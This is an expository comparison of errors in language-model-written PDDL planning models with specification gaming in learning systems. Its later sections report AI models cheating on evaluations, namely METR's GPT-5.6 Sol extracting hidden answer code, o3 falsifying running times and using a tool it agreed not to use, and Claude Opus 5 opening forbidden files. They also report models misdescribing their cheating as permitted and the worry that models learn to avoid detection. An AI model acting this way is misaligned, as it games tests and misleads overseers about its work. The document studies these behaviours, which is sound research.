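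Tantakoun and colleagues propose having a language model explain each step of a plan in plain English, judge whether the plan makes sense and then correct the domain model. This could catch permissive errors, because it examines plans that the planner has already accepted. They had not yet run the experiments. Their design discards any correction that leaves the task without a plan. In the damaged Gripper domain, restoring only the missing precondition makes larger tasks unsolvable, because a second error then takes effect. The method would discard this correct change and return to the permissive model.

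### Repairing until a plan exists

A loop that stops as soon as a planner succeeds has an obvious weakness. It receives a complaint only when the model allows too little, and any change that allows enough will end the complaint. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, give the example of a logistics file that omits a connection between two places. Their system uses the planner's messages to restore it with a small edit. But if the delivery file omits the road from C to B, several small edits make the task solvable:

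| Edit | Shortest plan | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| add the road from C to B | 8 actions | yes |
| add a road from C to A | 7 actions | no |
| stop "unload" from checking the truck's location | 6 actions | no |
| list p1 in A at the start instead of C | 4 actions | no |
| remove "p1 at A" from the goal | 4 actions | no |

The planner accepts all five. The user's description might lead the language model to the right one, but only if the model follows it closely. Smirnov and colleagues' correction messages include some risky suggestions. If no action can produce a goal fact, one suggestion is to remove that fact from the goal "if is not necessary". If a predicate has arguments of the wrong type, one suggestion is to remove the predicate, which could delete a precondition the action needs.

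None of these studies directly measured whether repair makes domain models more permissive. That would require running the generated model's plans in the true model before and after each repair and reporting the result separately. Oswald and colleagues run the generated model's plans in the true model, but they average the result with that of running correct plans in the generated model. In one suggestive result, gpt-5-nano averaged 50% on a domain called checkers, with a standard error that rounds to zero, using a search that stops once all the correct feedback plans run. Most likely, correct plans ran in the generated models, but almost none of the generated models' plans ran in the true one.

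The closest measurement concerns problem files. Rosa and colleagues' loop accepts a file if it parses, fits the domain, has a valid plan and satisfies the critic. They also compared each file with a reference, which the loop didn't use. With gpt-4.1-mini and 60 files per row, their published rates correspond to these counts:

| Tasks | Accepted, before and after repair | Matching the reference, before and after |
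|---|---|---|
| Planetarium, a benchmark of simple tasks | 20 and 30 | 11 and 12 |
| Depot, Logistics and Satellite | 24 and 25 | 40 and 34 |
| the same three, with an example in the prompt | 29 and 29 | 43 and 39 |
| tasks with time or numbers | 21 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| the same, with an example in the prompt | 34 and 44 | 2 and 4 |

Repair generally increased acceptance more than accuracy, and in two rows, files that had matched the reference no longer did after repair. This supports part of the concern, but a file that no longer matches may be more permissive, too restrictive, or just a different way of expressing the same task. The critic may have caused some of these mismatches, since it often rejected correct files and the loop then prompted the language model to change them.

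Jiang and colleagues' results don't settle the matter either. They fine-tuned small language models on correct problem files, which raised the share of parseable files with a plan from 9.7% to 80.1% for Llama 3.1-8B. Adding planner feedback raised it only to 80.7%, so repair could do little to help or harm. Their measure of agreement between generated and reference plans rose from 80.1% to 81.2%. That figure is hard to interpret because it exceeds the share of files with a plan, even though the benchmark's reference problems are all solvable.

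*AlgoPilot* (2026) offers some evidence against the concern. GLM-5 and Qwen3-Coder wrote both domain and problem files. They failed more than 3,800 times, but never because a valid plan gave a wrong answer. All the planner failures came from unsolvable or malformed files, often because Qwen3-Coder had written Python code instead of PDDL. Permissive errors may therefore be rare on some tasks, at least among failures that the benchmark can detect.

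Newer language models make far fewer errors in simple problem files. Rosa and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, whose files passed nearly all the automatic checks. On Planetarium without an example, the checks accepted all 59 files that GPT-5.5 completed, although 4 were not equivalent to the reference. All 60 of Opus 4.7's files were equivalent. On tasks with time or numbers, GPT-5.5 had 59 of 60 files accepted but only 4 matched the reference, while Opus 4.7 had 56 accepted and 15 matching. These tests gave the models a correct domain file. The studies that ran plans in both directions to test generated domain files used GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-5-mini, gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek-Chat, so they don't show how often stronger language models write permissive domain models.

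## Exact planning and specification gaming compared

Programs that learn by trial and error also exploit mistakes in the tasks people give them. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines its title term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Many of its roughly 60 examples come from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program called an agent tries actions in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to earn more.

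An unintended plan fits this definition if "specification" covers the whole planning task. Krakovna and colleagues use the word about as broadly, including a learning agent's training environment as well as its reward. *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a list from 2018, covers only behaviors that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A plan in which a truck unloads a parcel in a town it never reached would count as a hack, but a plan that leaves the truck in the wrong town at the end of the day might not.

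Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collect 26 accounts of surprising behavior and separate flawed rewards from flawed environments. This distinction is close to the one between a planner's goal or metric and its action model. They note that the boundary between the two kinds of flaw is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### Flawed objectives

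In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm wasn't touching the block, so holding it up earned nothing. The arm flipped the block over, which put the bottom face on top. Krakovna and colleagues explain that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

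This goal is underspecified, and a planner would exploit it in the same way. Suppose that in a planning model, flipping a block takes one action, "flip", but stacking it takes two, "pick up" and "stack". If the goal is only that the red block's bottom face is raised and the hand is empty, the shortest plan is a single flip. If the goal is "red on blue", the shortest plan is to pick up the red block and stack it on the blue one.

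Other flawed rewards resemble errors in the metric. CoastRunners is a boat-racing game in which players also earn points for hitting targets along the course. An agent trained on the game's score found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat repeatedly caught fire and crashed into other boats, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human players.

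The delivery task had a similar loop when "unload" had a negative cost, which left the task without an optimal plan. But a learner doesn't need an optimal policy, and can settle on a loop once it yields more reward than the alternatives the learner has tried.

The same thing happened in simulated battles in the computer game StarCraft II, where agents earned reward for damaging enemy units or their shields. Some enemies have shields that regenerate. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents let these enemies recover so that they could damage them again.

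### Flawed dynamics

A flaw in the environment corresponds to an error in the action model. In one experiment, two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a physics simulator, with one team rewarded for hiding and the other for finding the hiders. The first playground had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers then enclosed the playground and penalized agents for leaving it.

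Later, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't standing on the ground. In planning terms, the "move" action was missing the precondition that the agent be on the ground.

People wrote that simulator, but a program can also learn one from recordings of a game. An agent trained inside the learned copy may exploit errors that the real game doesn't have. *Model exploitation* means doing well in a model of the world because of its errors. Ha and Schmidhuber's *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018) describes a case from a version of Doom in which the player must dodge monsters' fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

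Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained a neural network on them to predict what happens next. They then trained a small controller program to play in the game as the network simulated it. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that sometimes kept the simulated monsters from firing at all. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements extinguished it. In the learned model, moving had a delete effect that it doesn't have in the real game.

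The network gives probabilities for what happens next, and a setting called the temperature controls how randomly the simulation chooses among the possibilities. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in the real game:

| Temperature | Average score in the learned model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
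| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play averaged 210 in the real game, so the two controllers that looked nearly perfect in the model had learned nothing useful. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the experiments, explains the first row. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never shoot, whatever the controller does. This is an omitted effect, and the controller benefits from it however it moves.

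At higher temperatures, the controller could no longer rely on the model's flaws. The controller trained at a temperature of 1.15 did better in the real game than in the model, although its scores varied widely from game to game. The model still miscounted the monsters, but this did little harm, much like a dormant error in a domain file.

### Flawed evaluators

Sometimes the flaw is in how people judge success. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated claw whose reward depended on the judgments of people who watched video clips of it. They saw the claw from only one angle, and it learned to look as if it was holding an object. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

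Similar problems now affect tests of language models that carry out long computer tasks. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy the task disallowed. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts:

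| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considers none of these estimates robust. The highest is far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably, and discarding the attempts leaves no data for several informative long tasks.

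Some language models interfere with the measurement itself. According to The Decoder's *Safety assessments show that OpenAI's o3 is probably the company's riskiest AI*, METR found that o3 falsified its running times in a speed test. The faulty "drive" action also produced a false measurement, because it used the distance from a town to itself and so recorded every trip as zero. But the domain's author made that mistake before planning began, whereas o3 changed the measurement during the test.

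Krakovna and colleagues call interference with the stored objective *reward tampering*. An ordinary classical planner can't do this because its actions change only facts and numbers in the model, and the goal and the formula for the metric stay fixed while it searches.

### The comparison in outline

| Question | Exact planner | Learned system |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the error? | in the actions, initial state, goal or metric | in the environment, learned model, reward or evaluator |
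| Is finding the exploit guaranteed? | yes, if every optimal plan needs it and an optimal planner finishes | no |
| Does it still work on execution? | usually not if the dynamics are false; yes if only the goal or costs are wrong | yes where the flawed reward or evaluator is in use; usually not outside a flawed simulator |
| Does it repeat exactly? | usually, with the same files, program and settings | often not |
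| How do people trace it? | they replay the plan and look for the faulty line | they watch the behavior and work out what earned the reward |
| How do people repair it? | they correct the line and plan again | they change the reward, environment or training, and usually retrain |
| Can the system represent what was intended? | only as far as the author wrote it down | game-playing agents usually can't; language models often can |

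### Where the exploit pays off

The most important difference is that a plan based on false dynamics usually fails when somebody carries it out. If "unload" doesn't check the truck's location, the last step of the 6-action parcel swap requires a driver in C to unload p1 in A. The driver can't do it, so the company discovers the problem. In CoastRunners, by contrast, the boat did collect its points, so no failure prompted anyone to look for a mistake.

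Much of this difference comes from where people test the result. A learner trained in a simulator with the faulty "unload" action would earn its reward for the 6-action swap every time, but its policy would fail on the real truck at the same step as the plan. The Doom controllers failed this way when they were moved to the real game. A learner trained on the real truck would never earn a reward for unloading p1 from a distance.

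A planner with a wrong objective also produces plans that work when executed. The truck that takes the ferry, whose fare the model omits, delivers both parcels, and the company pays the fare. The softbot that deletes a paper to save disk space does free the space. Execution therefore tends to reveal errors in the dynamics but not errors in the objective, whether a planner or a learner chose the actions.

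However, executing a plan is an unsafe way to test it, because a false precondition can cause damage before anyone notices that the plan has failed. For example, a plane might take off while a passenger is still boarding.

Learners that act in real systems can also exploit mistaken assumptions about the world without failing. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a traffic management system whose designers assume that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes. If that assumption is wrong, a capable agent could find a flaw and use it successfully, because the flaw exists in the real infrastructure.

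A planner working from the designers' model would miss that hole, because it can't use an action the model doesn't contain. It can exploit the dynamics only where the model wrongly permits something. An agent acting in the world can also find possibilities that nobody thought to forbid.

### Whether the exploit turns up

Given enough time and memory, an optimal planner will exploit a modeling error if every optimal plan uses it. A learner might not, because it has to come across the exploit while trying things out.

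Suppose a learner starts the delivery task by choosing at random among the applicable actions, in a simulator where "unload" doesn't check the truck's location. Five 6-action sequences complete the swap, since the truck can put p2 down in C at any point after loading it. A random 6-action attempt has about a 1 in 177 chance of following one of these sequences. The chance of missing all five is 57% after 100 attempts and 0.3% after 1,000.

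The two correct 8-action plans are much harder to find by chance. A random attempt of 8 actions follows one of them with a probability of 1 in 42,000. A learner that starts this way will therefore probably find the shortcut first, and the reward may then discourage it from looking further. (Real learners adjust their choices as they go, so these figures apply only to purely random exploration.)

Learned behavior can reveal an error by doing something the designers considered impossible. In an experiment with a simulated walking robot, researchers looked for as many gaits as possible, classified by how long each foot touched the ground. They assumed the robot couldn't move forward without using its feet. After they removed a rule that ended an attempt when the robot's body dropped too low, it fell over and slid along on its hips.

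This resembles giving a planner a forbidden state as its goal. However, if the robot had never found the sliding gait, the gait might still have been possible, whereas a complete planner can prove that a state is unreachable in its model.

Krakovna and colleagues expect correct specifications to become more important as learning algorithms improve. A very good algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one misses, so the weaker one ends up closer to what the designer wanted. Similarly, a satisficing planner may stop at a sensible plan before it finds the absurd one that an optimal planner would return.

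Recent evidence on language models only partly supports this expectation. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks whose context implies that the user expects honest work. Most of the tasks contain a planted clue to a way of cheating. Two older models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, found fewer clues than newer models did on matched tasks, and also cheated less often after finding one.

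The UK's AI Security Institute, by contrast, found no clear link between capability and cheating in cybersecurity tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, and that the institute considers training details an important influence. The two studies' findings are compatible if capability helps a model find an exploit while training affects whether it uses one, but neither study isolates these influences.

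### Repeating, tracing and repairing an exploit

A planner usually returns the same plan when it is run again with the same files and settings, so a reviewer can usually reproduce an absurd plan and study it. The plan can change if somebody reorders the actions in the file, or if the planner makes random choices or stops at a time limit.

Language models vary more than classical planners. In the UK institute's tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs. The cheating rate also depends on the software around the model. Phan and colleagues found that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had an average cheating rate of 41.6% with Meta's own agent software and 96.6% with a general-purpose alternative.

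A single clean run is therefore weak evidence about a learned system. Phan and colleagues also caution that a low score means only that an agent didn't take the opportunities they planted.

An exploit is easier to trace when people can read the model line by line. A reviewer who sees the truck unload a parcel from a distance can find the missing precondition in "unload". By contrast, the main prediction network in the Doom experiment had 1,678,785 parameters, and no single parameter represents the false rule that movement extinguishes fireballs.

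Researchers sometimes never fully explain an unintended behavior. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which one program chose the physical forces acting on two other agents. The program was meant to create useful challenges for one of them, but it seemed to tell the two apart and make the task easier for its partner. The researchers didn't establish exactly how.

Other exploits have simple causes and repairs. An agent playing *Pokémon Red* earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stayed near animated water and flowers in the starting town, where small changes in the picture kept counting as new. Its designer found the cause by studying the place where it was stuck. Raising the threshold for what counted as new was enough to make the agent explore the rest of the map.

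Correcting one error often exposes another in both kinds of system. After the researchers enclosed the hide-and-seek playground, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its outer wall. In StarCraft, agents trained without rewards for intermediate steps ran out of the area where the learning program controlled them, and the game's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle. When a modeler removes a planner's best shortcut, the next best one is still available.

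Programs that repair models can exploit their instructions too, as when Pozanco and colleagues' methods blocked a forbidden state by making useful actions impossible.

For learned simulators, *World Models* suggests collecting new data in the real game with the current controller, retraining the simulator, and repeating. This resembles the loop in which a plan fails in a more detailed model and the planner receives the reason. Raising the simulator's temperature is more like planning for several possible versions of an action. The simulator still has errors, but a policy that depends on one of them gets less reward.

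Fewer visible exploits don't necessarily mean a repair worked. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehavior. If future models showed much less of it, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. A classical plan lists every action the planner proposes, so a reviewer can at least check them all.

### Does a planner game anything?

Accusing a planner of gaming its task may seem unfair, because someone who games a rule usually understands its purpose and acts against it. A planner has only its input files and returns a plan that satisfies them, so if the plan is absurd, the modeler made a mistake in the files.

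But the same defense applies to a program that maximizes reward. In a competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters instead of pursuing the game's main goal. Dharna and colleagues write that these agents "did not know that this behavior was undesirable". Krakovna and colleagues likewise blame the misspecified task rather than the learning algorithm. They call specification gaming a "good sign" for someone who only wants to test the algorithm, because the agent has found a new way to achieve the stated objective.

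If a planner isn't gaming its specification because it doesn't know the task's purpose, then neither is the reinforcement learning agent that drives its boat in circles in a lagoon. Krakovna and colleagues' definition of specification gaming requires neither knowledge nor intent, so it can apply to both. Restricting the term to deliberate behavior would exclude most of the classic reinforcement learning cases along with the unintended plans.

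The defense is more exact for a planner, though, because a learner may not pursue the objective it was trained on. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, another agent visited them in the right order, and the learner earned reward by following it. The researchers then replaced that agent with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The learner kept following, even though it could observe that it was receiving negative reward.

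Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The reward was correct throughout, but the learner had acquired the goal of following its guide. A sound classical planner can't make this mistake, because it reads the goal from each new problem file and checks it against the final state. Correcting the specification therefore corrects a planner's goal, but it may not correct a learner's.

### When a system can state what people want

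Ignorance is a weaker excuse for a language model that can describe what the user wants. In an example from Phan and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven of its designs failed, it searched for a colleague's submitted work. A summary of its reasoning stated that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but its next command opened the file.

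The Decoder reports a similar case with o3. In a test by Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI systems, the model agreed not to use a particular tool and later used it. Both cases show that a model can state a restriction and then violate it, but not how often this happens or whether the statement reflects what determined the model's behavior.

Asking a model about its conduct is also an unreliable check. In the UK institute's tests, the models described their behavior as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. Even when they acknowledged actions that the institute counted as cheating, they often described those actions as permitted. The institute notes that "cheating" doesn't necessarily imply an intention to deceive.

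A system that understands instructions allows one new kind of repair, telling it in words what not to do. Phan and colleagues added either "Don't cheat!" or a reminder that the agent should submit its own work. These instructions could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more often when reminded to submit its own work.

Once "unload" has a precondition that the truck must be in the town, no legal plan can unload a parcel anywhere else. An instruction to a language model changes how often the model does something but doesn't make the action impossible. Krakovna and colleagues raise the broader question of whether a system could correct its designers' false assumptions instead of exploiting them. So that question remains open even for systems that can state what the designers wanted.

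Unclear instructions can also make a model look worse than it is. In an earlier chess test by Dean Valentine, the prompt asked agents to beat "current best-in-class chess algorithms", which left it unclear whether they could use a chess program for help. Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate "chess ability with other players". Cheating fell sharply after this one-sentence change, so some of the earlier behavior probably came from the unclear prompt.

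The clearer wording didn't remove the problem for every model. On the chess and Go tasks in CheatBench, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated, while Grok 4.7 always did. Across all ten task categories, scores ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. Agents that said they suspected an honesty test didn't cheat less.

Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* describes a newer comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which shows a similar spread. Over 25 scenarios, the rates ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 again had a low rate, at 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 a high one, at 50.9%. The scenarios differ from those in CheatBench, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but both sets of results suggest that developers can influence how often a model exploits a flawed task. Two optimal planners can't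 differ in this way, because given the parcel swap and the faulty "unload", both must return a plan that relies on the error.
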